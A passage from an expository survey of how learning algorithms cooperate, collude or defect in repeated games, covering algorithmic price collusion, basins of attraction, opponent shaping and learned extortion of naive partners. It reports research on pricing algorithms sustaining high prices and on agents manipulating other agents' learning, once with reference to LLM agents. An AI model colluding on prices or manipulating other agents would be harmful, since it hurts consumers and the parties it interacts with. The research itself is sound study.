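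To look for such a scheme, they let learning finish, then forced one seller to undercut the other for one period. The rival lowered its price in response, and both prices then gradually returned to their earlier levels. Punishment that ends after a few periods resembles win-stay-lose-shift more than grim trigger.

Two further results supported their reading. In about half of the sessions, each seller's prices were a best reply to the rival's strategy in the situations that arose, and the average loss from imperfect replies was only 0.2 percent. Profits also depended on how much the sellers valued future profits, as a threat of punishment would imply. When the discount factor fell to 0.35, the sellers' share of the collusive profit dropped to 16 percent. The share rose slightly at still lower discount factors, which Calvano and colleagues attribute to a side effect on the speed of learning.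 The sellers very rarely played best replies in all 225 states, as subgame perfection requires.

### Whether the response is a punishment

A price war followed by recovery is weak evidence on its own that learners punish and forgive, because two players using win-shift-lose-shift can produce a similar pattern. If one defects when it was due to cooperate, the other defects in the next round and both cooperate in the round after. An observer who saw only those rounds could take the second defection for punishment, although the first defector came out ahead.

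Economists now distinguish genuine collusion, in which punishment sustains high prices, from spurious collusion, in which prices stay high because the algorithms have failed to find a profitable price cut. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) classifies its main result, that Q-learning firms can lock in high prices, as spurious. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) notes that researchers have questioned how robust both kinds are.

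In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues defended their original reading against Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, whose sellers also kept prices high, but without looking ahead. Calvano and colleagues argue that algorithms learn genuinely collusive strategies when they explore by trying prices at random. Algorithms that try new prices only because their starting values were too optimistic may never learn what a price cut is worth.

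In the most detailed challenge, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same simulated market, froze their tables and repeated the forced price cut. The original pattern appeared in nearly all pairs. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and in 1,006 the sellers returned to their earlier behaviour, after about five periods on average. The forced cut lost money in 92 percent of pairs.

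They then forced one seller to raise its price instead. In 960 pairs the rival still responded by cutting its price, and the same recovery followed. Epivent and Lambin had already found this reaction to price rises. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also started each pair from all 225 states and found that 914 pairs always ended up in the same place. They regard this as the key test, because such a pair will recover from any disturbance.

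That test is less decisive than they suggest, because a response can be indiscriminate and still deter defection. Two win-stay-lose-shift players also return to mutual cooperation from all four states, and they punish any mismatch, whoever caused it. Yet their strategies form a subgame-perfect equilibrium in the running game.

The profit from deviating is better evidence. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso computed each seller's best reply to its rival's frozen strategy and found that it would raise the seller's discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. Both sellers were already playing best replies in only one pair. A single price cut usually lost money, but a series of prices planned around the rival's reactions usually raised profit. The sellers never discovered such plans because they had mostly stopped exploring by the time their rivals' behaviour settled. Win-shift-lose-shift persists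 because of the same failure, but the sellers' tables have over 400 times as many entries.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the equilibrium play that Calvano and colleagues reported in half of their sessions. Some of the difference comes from training. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped after two million periods, whether or not behaviour had settled, and restarted play from a random state every 10,000 periods. When they trained five pairs by the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best reply fell to 10.4 percent, which is still substantial, though five pairs are very few. They also suspect that the original check was weaker, testing only whether changing one price is profitable if the seller then returns to its learned strategy. That strategy may respond poorly to situations that were rare in training, and a better plan for those situations can make a price cut profitable.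 But Calvano and colleagues describe their check as a comparison with the best response to the rival's final strategy, which sounds like the stricter test, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

The two groups agree that the sellers' learned strategies are specific to the pair that trained together. When Calvano and colleagues matched sellers from different sessions and let them continue learning, the sellers' share of the collusive profit fell from 85 to about 20 percent before partly recovering. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did the same with learning switched off, and the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13 on a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

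In the dilemma, two rules that each sustain some cooperation when both players follow the same one can work poorly together. At R = 48, two win-stay-lose-shift players each earn 48 a round, and two win-shift-lose-shift players average 36.5. When one of each meet, they repeat a three-round cycle in which both cooperate, then only the win-stay-lose-shift player cooperates, then both defect. The win-stay-lose-shift player averages about 28 points, barely more than it would earn from permanent mutual defection, and its partner averages 41.

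The dispute affects what a regulator could usefully do. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* treats the learned strategies as an implicit penal code, in which a deviation by either seller triggers a punishment, and proposes to detect and dismantle those punishments. It relies on the work of Calvano and colleagues for evidence that they exist. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, removing the threats would not address what keeps prices high, and disrupting established pairs of sellers would be more effective. The benefit of disrupting pairs might not last, however, because Calvano and colleagues' rematched sellers began to coordinate again after tens of thousands of periods.

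## Which of several equilibria learners settle on

Mutual grim trigger and mutual defection are both equilibria of the running game. Kasberger and colleagues' Q-learners almost always ended up defecting, while people cooperated in most rounds. Which equilibrium players reach depends largely on how much payoff a player loses by trying to cooperate with a partner who defects.

### The basin of attraction of always defect

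Economists measure that loss by supposing that each player chooses between only two strategies for the whole repeated game. The table shows the player's expected total payoff in the running example.

| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays grim trigger** | 160 | 87 |
| **Player always defects** | 125 | 100 |

Cooperating earns 35 points more than defecting against a partner who plays grim trigger, and 13 points less against one who always defects. If p is the probability that the partner plays grim trigger, cooperating is better when 35p > 13(1 − p), or p > 13/48 ≈ 0.27. This threshold is the size of the basin of attraction of always defect, the highest probability of facing grim trigger at which always defecting is still a best reply.

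With R = 32, mutual cooperation is worth 128, so cooperating against grim trigger earns only 3 points more than defecting. The basin is 13/16, or about 0.81. Cooperation is an equilibrium in both games, but at R = 32 a player should attempt it only when more than 81 percent sure that the partner is playing grim trigger.

An equilibrium is risk-dominant if its strategy is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to play either strategy. Grim trigger therefore risk-dominates always defect when the basin is smaller than one half, as it is at R = 40 but not at R = 32. For any payoffs,

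basin = (P − S) / (P − S + G), where G = R − T + δ(R − P)/(1 − δ).

G is the 35-point advantage of cooperating against grim trigger, and P − S is the 13-point loss from cooperating against a constant defector. Cooperation through grim trigger is an equilibrium whenever G is positive, regardless of the sucker's payoff S, but the basin of attraction of constant defection depends on S. If S were 0 instead of 12, the basin would grow from 0.27 to 0.42, while the equilibrium threshold would stay at δ = 0.4.

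Cooperation also requires more patience to be risk dominant than to be an equilibrium. At R = 40, δ must be above 0.61 for risk dominance and above 0.4 for equilibrium. At R = 32, the thresholds are 0.82 and 0.72.

### How well the basin predicts human play

Boczoń, Vespa and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty*, report that people in the two-player experiments surveyed by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) tended to cooperate little where the basin measure was large and often where it was small. A basin of one half is a convenient dividing line.

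If the measure works because people doubt their partners, more partners should make cooperation rarer. Suppose four players must all cooperate for anyone to benefit, and the payoffs otherwise match the running game. Cooperating is then the better choice only if the probability that all three partners cooperate is above 0.27. If their choices are independent, each must cooperate with a probability above 0.65. Boczoń and colleagues tested this extension of the measure with groups of two and four. It predicted how people played as the supergame went on, but not their first moves.

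Letting participants chat before playing also removed much of the doubt about what their partners intended. In one game, chat raised cooperation at the start from less than 1 percent to 95 percent, and cooperation over the whole supergame reached 80 percent. The basin measure therefore applies when players have to guess their partners' intentions, but is no longer a good guide when they can ask.

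### From beliefs to learning rates

A Q-learner has no beliefs about its partner, so the measure might not apply to it. Kasberger and colleagues note that Boczoń and co-authors have also tested the measure on Q-learners with two internal states. In the six of Kasberger and colleagues' own twelve settings where the basin is below 0.17, their baseline learners cooperated at least 31 percent of the time. In the other six, where it is above 0.22, they cooperated at most 9 percent of the time. The basin therefore ranks the settings well for these algorithms, but one half is far too high as a dividing line.

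In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer looked for a better dividing line using a model from evolutionary game theory, in which a share p of a large population plays grim trigger and the rest always defect. Members meet at random, and the strategy that earns more spreads. In the running example, p falls towards 0 if it starts below 0.27 and rises towards 1 if it starts above.

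This movement resembles a ball rolling off a hill whose peak is at 0.27. One valley is full defection and the other is full cooperation, and the depth of each valley measures how strongly it attracts the population. Schaefer calls these depths kinetic energies, and his simulations showed cooperation starting to emerge among Q-learners at the point where

(depth of cooperation valley) / (depth of defection valley) = δ/(1 − δ) × K(α) × ε.

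The left side depends on the game's payoffs and discount factor. On the right, δ/(1 − δ) is the expected number of further rounds, which is 3 in the running game, and ε is the exploration rate. K(α) corrects for the learning rate α. Schaefer estimated K(α) from the simulations, and it rises from about 31 at α = 0.01 to about 1,430 at α = 0.1.

In the running game, the left side is 14.3. If the learning and exploration rates are both 0.01, the right side is 0.94, so the formula predicts cooperation. If both are 0.1, the right side is 429, and it predicts defection. With exploration held at 0.01, the prediction changes from cooperation to defection at a learning rate between 0.06 and 0.07. This agrees with Ding and colleagues' finding that slow learning protects cooperation when exploration continues.

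Schaefer argues that the two depths contain information that the basin leaves out. But if q is the size of the basin, working out the depths gives

(depth of cooperation valley) / (depth of defection valley) = (1 − q)³(1 + q) / [q³(2 − q)].

The ratio therefore depends only on the basin. The formula adds a threshold that depends on the discount factor and the learner's settings. When K(α) × ε equals 1, cooperation requires a basin below 0.50 at δ = 0.5, below 0.40 at δ = 0.75 and below 0.25 at δ = 0.95.

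### How well the frontier fits

Schaefer simulated 150,000 combinations of payoffs, discount factors, learning rates and exploration rates, with 100 pairs of learners for each. Every pair remembered one round and played for a million rounds. Well within the range where cooperation is an equilibrium, the share of cooperative pairs rose sharply near the frontier. Closer to the minimum for grim trigger, the share rose more gradually, and some slow learners cooperated where the formula predicts defection. The running game falls in this less predictable region.

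A pair counted as cooperative if it could leave mutual defection and neither player ended up exploited more than half the time. That definition excludes grim trigger and includes win-shift-lose-shift, whose users cooperate only every second round. Most cooperative pairs used win-stay-lose-shift, win-shift-lose-shift or always cooperate. Always cooperate, which is never an equilibrium, tended to replace win-stay-lose-shift far above the frontier. The frontier is therefore a better predictor of whether learners escape permanent defection than of which equilibrium they reach.

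To compare algorithms with people, Schaefer used 24 experimental settings from Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, counting first-round choices in each person's seventh supergame. He matched each setting to the 100 simulated cases with the most similar distances from the frontier and from the grim-trigger minimum. The correlation between human and algorithmic cooperation was above 0.8. A high correlation means that both tend to rise in similar settings, but their levels can still differ, so the result is compatible with the wide gap that Kasberger and colleagues found in the running game.

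People's learning and exploration rates are not known, so Schaefer set K(α) × ε to 1 for them. A simpler rule says that cooperation is favoured when the basin is below one half, and his frontier gave a different prediction in only one setting. The basin there was 0.35, so the simpler rule favoured cooperation and his frontier did not. Fewer than half of the participants cooperated, as his frontier predicts, but there were only 20 of them.

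Schaefer says he has no theory of why the frontier takes this form. The formula summarises a large set of simulations, and learners with other settings may not follow it. For example, Kasberger and colleagues' baseline learners had a learning rate of 0.15, which is outside the range Schaefer studied, and they explored less over time.

### When imprecise estimates help

More accurate information doesn't necessarily lead two learners to cooperate. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) isolated the effect of random error by varying how much experience learners gathered before each change of behaviour. Their agents remembered one round and used a close relative of Q-learning that values the next state by the agent's average behaviour there, including random moves. In the main example, the payoffs were T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S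 = −0.2.

Barfuss and Meylahn first gave the learners perfect information about each other. If both learners switched immediately to a best reply, at most 4 of the 256 possible pairs of rules led to win-stay-lose-shift, whatever the payoffs, discount factor or exploration rate. If each instead moved its estimates only part of the way toward their new values, 40 to 50 percent of random starting values led to win-stay-lose-shift, provided that the learning and exploration rates were below about 0.1. The rest ended in always defect or grim trigger. Grim trigger supports cooperation only until someone makes a random move, so Barfuss and Meylahn don't count it as robustly cooperative.

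The learners then had to rely on samples instead of perfect information. Each learner kept its behaviour fixed for 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, averaged what it had observed, and adjusted. With a discount factor of 0.99, a learning rate of 0.3 and an exploration rate of 0.1, over 80 percent of 1,000 runs reached win-stay-lose-shift. The shares of runs in always defect and grim trigger rose and then fell, so many pairs must have reached those equilibria and later left them.

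A learner leaves defection when chance makes cooperating look better than it is. In a finite sample, the learner and its partner may randomly cooperate in the same rounds unusually often, which raises the learner's estimate of the value of cooperating. If that estimate exceeds its estimate for defecting, the learner changes its behaviour and its partner has to adapt. Such estimation errors can also disrupt cooperation, so they promote it only if learners leave defection more easily than they leave the cooperative strategy win-stay-lose-shift.

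Barfuss and Meylahn offer this difference in stability as a hypothesis but don't prove it. The gaps between the true values of the two moves make it plausible. Leaving exploration aside, cooperating against a constant defector lowers the player's total by 0.2 in their game, while defecting once against win-stay-lose-shift lowers it by 0.49. Reversing the preference for defection therefore takes a smaller error in the estimated values than reversing the preference for cooperation.

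The comparison reverses in the running game. With the same discount factor of 0.99, the gap is 13 points for always defect and 4.85 for win-stay-lose-shift. At δ = 0.75, the gaps are 13 and 1.25. Random error might therefore push learners towards defection in this game, and we should not expect the 80 percent figure to hold for other payoffs.

Even in the favourable game, learners that adjusted after every round needed about a million rounds to reach high cooperation, while those that averaged over large samples needed about 100,000. The result held across many sample sizes, but an exploration rate of 0.3 kept cooperation low, and very little exploration made learning slow. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that an influential early study by Sandholm and Crites found little cooperation between two learners partly because its runs were too short.

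Another way to reduce the influence of the starting point is to let agents learn a bias towards one move. In *Learned Collusion* (2023), agents choose moves using their Q-values but can systematically favour one, for instance by cooperating even when their estimate for defecting is slightly higher. They also learn how large this bias should be, and the biases that prove stable strongly promote cooperation whatever the initial Q-values. The outcome then depends more on which biases the designer allows than on where learning begins.

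### Several ways to cooperate

The folk theorem allows many cooperative outcomes, including unequal ones, and learning does not necessarily narrow them down. *Reinforcement Learning, Collusion, and the Folk Theorem* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb, 2024) shows that several standard learning processes can also arrive at a wide range of payoffs in repeated games with limited memory.

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation stands out among the cooperative outcomes. In the running example, it gives the players the highest total, 80 points a round, and divides it equally. An outcome that players converge on because it stands out in this way is called a focal equilibrium, an idea that goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling.

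Other games have no outcome with both features. In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers, and both get nothing if they go to different concerts. Each cell shows the payoffs of player 1 and player 2.

| | Both choose Bach | Both choose Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric version | 3, 2 | 2, 3 |
| Asymmetric version | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the symmetric version, the players can alternate between concerts or follow a coin flip that both can see. Either way, each averages 2.5 a round. Turn-taking needs only one round of memory, since each player can choose Stravinsky after both attend Bach, and Bach after both attend Stravinsky. The players still have to agree on where to start, which is why the identical learners of Barfuss, Donges and Kurths never learned to take turns.

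The asymmetric version has at least three reasonable solutions, each best by a different impartial standard. Always choosing Bach gives the highest total, 5 points. Always choosing Stravinsky gives the worse-off player the most, 2 points. Alternating equally between the two gives the players 3 and 1.5 points, which has the highest product, another common standard of fairness.

In laboratory volunteer's dilemmas, where one member has to bear a cost for the whole group, people with equal costs come to take turns, but when one member has a lower cost, that member does most of the volunteering. Deciding who should bear the cost can get in the way of cooperation. In one of Boczoń and colleagues' experiments, a group of four succeeded if any two members cooperated. People cooperated less than in pairs where both had to cooperate, even though the group of four had more ways to succeed.

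### Agents trained apart

Incompatible ideas of fairness can prevent cooperation between agents that are each designed to cooperate. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) compared agents trained together with agents trained separately and then paired, as might happen if two companies built negotiating systems independently.

One algorithm, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, first learns a joint plan that maximises a chosen measure of welfare. It also learns how to punish its partner, and switches to punishment when the partner departs from the plan. Another algorithm takes its partner's learning into account and has no explicit measure of welfare.

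In the prisoner's dilemma and a related game of collecting coins, separately trained agents usually cooperated, because there was only one obvious way to cooperate. In the asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, agents with the same measure of welfare did slightly worse with new partners, and agents with different measures did much worse. Two agents that insist on different concerts earn nothing, although even the less-favoured player would have earned 1 point by giving in. The algorithm without a measure of welfare had the same problem because it settled on different solutions in different training runs, so its agents could clash even though nobody had chosen conflicting measures for them.

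Stastny and colleagues also designed an asymmetric coin game that includes a temptation to defect. The players can collect some coins only together, which always gives the highest total but benefits one player more. Under a standard that penalizes inequality, the other player may sometimes take a coin alone. The table gives the scores of separately trained pairs, on a scale where 0 is a complete failure to cooperate and 1 is the best possible result by at least one of the two standards.

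| | Player 2: highest total | Player 2: less inequality | Player 2: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: highest total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Player 1: less inequality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Player 1: either** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The two mixed pairs score very differently, 0.12 and 0.92, probably because disagreement matters only when one player claims more than the other's standard allows. If the disadvantaged player takes a coin alone to reduce inequality, a partner whose standard is the highest total treats this as defection and punishes it. If the standards are swapped, the favoured player would allow the extra coin, but the disadvantaged player never takes it. Stastny and colleagues confirm that their agents sometimes punished moves that served another impartial standard.

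Their remedy is an agent that accepts several standards. Before punishing, it checks whether the partner's behaviour fits another standard on its list. If so, it picks a standard from the list again at random. The table's last row and column show the effect. When player 2 wants less inequality, making player 1 flexible raises the score from 0.12 to 0.91. In Bach or Stravinsky, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists shared no standard.

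A flexible agent, which accepts either standard, ends up following its partner's if the partner accepts only one. Each designer therefore has a reason to build a stubborn agent and hope the other side's is flexible. Two stubborn agents can't both benefit from this. If player 1 insists on Bach and player 2 on Stravinsky, and each solution is an equilibrium, player 1 can average at most 2 points and player 2 at most 1. If either averaged more, that player could gain by abandoning the other's preferred solution, so that solution would not be an equilibrium.

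The remedy also assumes that each agent knows its partner's payoffs and that the designers have listed the relevant standards in advance. An agent that doesn't know what its partner gains from a move would find it much harder to tell whether the partner is defecting or following a different idea of fairness.

### Agreeing on the goal but not on the risk

Two agents may agree on which equilibrium is better and still fail to reach it because one of them dislikes the risk of trying for it more than the other does. The stag hunt is an example. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who pursues it alone gets nothing. The choice between grim trigger and always defect has the same structure, with mutual cooperation corresponding to catching the stag.

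*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) simulates human-like and standard agents in classic two-move games, including the stag hunt. The standard agents are Q-learners that maximise expected payoff. The human-like agents follow prospect theory, a psychological model in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Losses count about 2.25 times as much as equal gains, each additional unit of gain or loss matters less, and people overweight small probabilities. Some of the human-like agents know the payoffs from the start, while others must learn them.

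In some games, the prospect-theory agents played almost like standard agents, while in others they showed the anomalies that the theory predicts or behaved in unexpected ways. Prospect theory does not change the pure-strategy equilibria when the reference point is the outcome an agent expects in equilibrium. In a stag hunt, both hunting the stag and both hunting hares therefore remain equilibria, and loss aversion can only affect which one the agents reach.

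The running game shows how large that effect could be. Suppose a human-like player takes the 100 points from mutual defection as its reference point. Mutual cooperation is then a gain of 60, and cooperating with a constant defector is a loss of 13. With the usual values for loss aversion and diminishing effect, and with undistorted probabilities, the basin of attraction of always defect grows from 0.27 to 0.52. Adding prospect theory's distorted probabilities raises it to about 0.56. Cooperation is therefore no longer risk-dominant for this player.

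If the reference point is zero instead, every total is a gain, and the basin is 0.28 before probabilities are distorted, almost the same as for a standard learner. A human-like player who expects no more than zero would therefore attempt cooperation in nearly the same circumstances as a standard learner, but one who expects 100 points would refuse to cooperate with a partner whom the standard learner would trust.

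## Learners that allow for their partner's learning

A learner's moves influence how its partner will play later, because the partner learns partly from them. Most of the learners described so far ignore this and treat the partner's current strategy as fixed each time they update. Agents that account for their partner's learning can reach cooperation where others end up defecting, though they often begin by exploiting partners that don't do the same.

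### Why payoff gradients lead to defection

A policy-gradient agent with one round of memory adjusts five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the states CC, CD, DC and DD. Each update moves them in the direction that raises the agent's expected total payoff fastest. Researchers call the agent a naive learner if it calculates that direction as though its partner will never change.

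Two naive learners usually end up defecting. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained 50 such pairs on a dilemma in which each player received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Players averaged −1.98 a round. The discount factor was 0.96, and grim trigger needs only 0.5 to sustain cooperation with these payoffs, so impatience can't explain the result.

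*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* gives a simple reason that applies to players who respond only to their partner's last move. Suppose a player gives up c to cooperate and the partner gains b. Let r be the partner's chance of cooperating after a cooperative move, minus its chance after a defection. Each extra cooperative move then loses the player c and brings back r × b, so a naive learner becomes more cooperative only if r is greater than c/b. If c is half of b and the partner's two probabilities are drawn at random, only one partner in eight has an r that high, so most pairs start by moving towards defection. In the running game, where these amounts vary slightly with the other player's move, r must be above roughly 0.58 at δ = 0.75.

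The same paper shows that naive learning can produce cooperation in a large and varied population. In its simulation, 2,500 agents each adjusted to all the others at once. When every agent had the same learning rate, they all ended up defecting. When the rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39, the population settled on a forgiving version of tit-for-tat, which cooperated almost always after cooperation and about half the time after defection.

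In both populations, the agents first stopped forgiving defections. The outcome then depended on how many of them still returned cooperation. Slow learners had changed little by then, so enough of them still returned it that the rest did better by cooperating. A single pair of identical learners has no other agents to sustain cooperation in this way.

### Counting the partner's next update

Foerster and colleagues' method, known as LOLA, changes what the agent maximises. Instead of its payoff against the partner's present policy, it maximises its payoff against the policy the partner will have after one more naive update. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two policies and V₁ and V₂ the two players' expected totals, the agent moves θ₁ in the direction of

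∂V₁/∂θ₁ + η × (∂V₁/∂θ₂) × (∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂).

The first term is the naive gradient. The added term is the product of the partner's learning rate η, the effect of the partner's policy on the agent's payoff, and the effect of the agent's policy on the partner's gradient.

For example, suppose an agent in the running game opens with defection, always answers defection with defection, and answers cooperation with cooperation half the time. Its partner ignores the past and cooperates in 10 percent of rounds. Raising the agent's chance of returning cooperation from 0.5 to 0.6 would lower its payoff by about 0.4 points per supergame, so a naive learner reduces that chance instead.

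But the change would also affect what the partner learns. If the partner's learning rate is 0.001, its next update lowers its cooperation rate to 8.6 percent when the agent keeps its chance of returning cooperation at 0.5, but only to 9.4 percent when the agent raises that chance to 0.6. The difference is worth about 0.6 points to the agent, so a LOLA agent raises the chance. Once it passes about 0.68, the partner also gains by cooperating and begins to cooperate more.

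In the same dilemma where naive pairs averaged −1.98, LOLA pairs averaged −1.06, and 81 percent of them learned tit-for-tat. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled play, they averaged −1.17. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54. Both did better than two naive learners, but the LOLA agent gained more. Foerster and colleagues also built an agent that assumed its partner used LOLA. Against a LOLA partner it earned −1.17, less than the −1.04 that two ordinary LOLA agents earned in that comparison.

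The main weakness is that a LOLA agent must know its partner's policy, payoffs and learning rule. Foerster and colleagues let the agent estimate the policy from the partner's moves. They tested this in a game where two players collect coins of two colours, and taking a coin of the other player's colour harms that player. LOLA agents that knew each other's policies took their own colour about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for those that had to estimate them. The agents that estimated policies still assumed that their partner was a naive learner.

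That assumption is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to influence the other without having to adapt itself. The added term can also push a pair away from a stable point where naive learners would settle. According to the overview in *LOQA* (2024), later methods either made the two agents' assumptions about each other consistent or blended LOLA with a more stable learning rule.

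Accounting for a partner's learning makes cooperation more likely but does not guarantee it. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (2026) compared ordinary policy gradients with a method that accounts for the partner's learning, using the same 441 starting points in a stag hunt. The share of starting points that led to cooperation was 27.0 percent with ordinary policy gradients and 42.6 percent with the other method.

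Another line of work replaces the partner's gradient with estimates of how good each outcome is for the partner. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) sets out a formula that Duque and colleagues derived in 2025. It uses a move's advantage, which is how much better the move is than the agent's average in that state. For two players, the agent replaces its own advantage with

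own advantage + weight × (discounted sum of own past advantages) × (partner's advantage).

The added term favours moves that benefit the partner when the agent has recently done better than expected, and moves that hurt the partner when the agent has done worse. Influencing the partner's learning therefore becomes a form of reciprocity.

### Many supergames as one decision problem

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) removed the need to know the partner's learning rule. Its agent plays a series of supergames with a partner that updates its policy between them. The agent remembers the whole series, so it can see the partner's behaviour change, and it maximises its total payoff over the series. As long as the partner's learning rule stays the same, the partner's learning is part of the environment, and the series becomes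 an ordinary single-agent decision problem.

One difficulty is that partners usually learn from a batch of supergames played in parallel. Suppose a batch has 100 supergames, and an agent loses 10 points by cooperating in one of them. This shifts the partner's next update slightly, so the agent earns 0.2 points more in each of the next 100 supergames. Cooperating is worthwhile, because the agent gains 20 points in total and loses only 10. But an agent that tracked only one supergame and its successor would weigh a gain of 0.2 points against the loss of 10 and learn to defect.

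Meulemans and colleagues' learning rule credits each move with the rewards that follow in its own supergame and in the later supergames of the whole batch. They prove that the resulting gradient estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average. Unlike LOLA, the rule doesn't need second derivatives. They also argue that an earlier method, M-FOS, gives too much weight to the current supergame and too little to the effect on the partner's learning.

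### From exploitation to mutual cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues first studied agents with one round of memory and exact gradients, which removed sampling noise. Against naive learners, learning-aware agents developed the strategy that Press and Dyson called extortion in 2012. The partner does better by cooperating, but the extorting agent takes most of the gain.

In the running game, an extortionist could cooperate 76 percent of the time after CC, 81 percent of the time after DC, and never after its partner defects. Over a long supergame, the partner gets 25 points a round by always defecting and 33.6 by always cooperating, in which case the extortionist gets 42.3. A naive learner adjusts its strategy to raise its own payoff, so it learns to cooperate even though the extortionist gets more. Learning-aware agents learned to extort even when they started out always defecting.

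Meulemans and colleagues then paired two extortionists, and both became cooperative. Two players using the strategy above would soon be stuck in mutual defection, because neither cooperates after the other defects. But each faces a partner that rewards cooperation, so each can raise its payoff by cooperating more.

Both stages can happen in one mixed population. Naive members make extortion more profitable than defection, and learning-aware members make cooperation more profitable than extortion. Always defecting was no longer an equilibrium in this population, and agents that started out defecting learned to cooperate. A population of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. None of them changed its policy during a series, so they could not observe how their moves affected another agent's learning.

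This account also explains when LOLA works. Meulemans and colleagues varied how many partner updates LOLA agents looked ahead. With few updates the agents cooperated, but with many they tried to extort each other and earned little. To confirm this, they froze a policy trained with 20 updates of look-ahead and matched it with a new naive learner. The frozen policy extorted the learner. Adding more of the ordinary gradient to the long look-ahead improved the results.

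The next experiment replaced exact gradients with recurrent neural networks that learned from sampled play and were not told which kind of partner they faced. These agents extorted naive learners and cooperated with each other. They failed to cooperate when they were trained with M-FOS or with a version of the rule that ignored the batch, or when the population had no naive learners.

Within a series, the agents rarely defected at first and exploited the naive learner towards the end. A fixed number of supergames should produce this pattern, because near the end the partner has few updates left in which to respond. The agents therefore cooperated early to shape the partner's learning for later gain, much as a player cooperates with a grim-trigger partner until the last round.

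Results were similar in CleanUp-lite, a more complex game in which two players harvest apples that grow faster when someone cleans a nearby river, and either player can temporarily freeze the other. Learning-aware agents got naive partners to do more of the cleaning and to freeze them less often. The naive partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by the other methods. When two learning-aware agents met after training in a mixed population, they shared the cleaning more evenly than agents trained by those methods.

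### Learning about the partner during the game

The naive learners in these experiments change only between supergames. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) asked in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* whether adaptation within a single game could replace these learners. Their agents used networks that took the whole history of a 100-round game as input. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies with randomly drawn cooperation probabilities, and had to infer from its partner's moves which kind it was facing.

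Agents trained in this way came to cooperate with each other. They defected instead when training left out the fixed strategies, so that they had no need to identify different partners, or when they were told at the start who their partner was. An agent that already knows its partner's type doesn't have to adapt to the partner's early moves, so the partner has less opportunity to influence it.

Weis and colleagues tested this explanation in stages. They first trained an agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to find a good reply to each during the game. They then froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one. Two of these extortionists moved towards cooperation when trained against each other.

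Agents that used a learned model of the game to simulate the next 15 rounds before moving reached the last stage reliably. Agents trained with a standard policy-gradient method also moved towards cooperation, but some pairs later returned to defection. In the mixed population, both methods led to cooperation. This evidence all comes from small networks playing one game. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) applies the older division between a naive learner and a slower, learning-aware agent to language models.

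In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a computer search to find a learning rule. During training, a network proposed changes to an agent's policy after each match, and the search adjusted the network to raise the agent's payoff over 100 matches. The finished rule uses only the agent's own payoffs and the moves it has seen. It had the highest average score in a five-game tournament that included methods that could read their partner's policy.

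The learner's cooperation with copies of itself is weaker evidence about self-interest, because when two copies trained together, Lee and colleagues scored each by the average of both players' payoffs, which already rewards cooperation. At first, 40 percent of its training partners were copies, 40 percent were naive learners, and the remaining 20 percent were players that almost always cooperated or almost always defected.

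### A partner that outwaits any learner

An agent that succeeds with its training partners may fail with others. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* that no learning algorithm can guarantee success with every adaptive partner, even if the partners always forgive mistakes.

In their pure coordination game, both players choose one of N actions each round, and the learner scores 1 if the choices match and 0 otherwise. Loftin and Oliehoek compare the learner's long-run average with what it would have earned by playing the best single action from the start, allowing for how the partner would have reacted. They exclude partners that never forgive, such as grim trigger, by requiring that if the learner commits to one action for good, its long-run average is the same whatever happened before.

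Even with this restriction, for any algorithm and any number of actions N of at least 3, some partner makes the learner fall short by almost ½ × ((N − 2)/N)² points a round or more. With ten actions, that is almost 0.32 points out of a possible 1.

The partner achieves this by outwaiting the learner, whose algorithm it knows:

- **If the learner eventually settles on one action,** the partner plays at random until the learner has almost certainly settled. It then starts matching one particular action, the one the learner was least likely to choose.
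- **If the learner never stops switching,** the partner calculates how long the learner is likely to stay with its current action. It plays at random for that long and would start matching only afterwards. With ten actions, the learner averages about 0.1, although committing to any of them would have earned 1.

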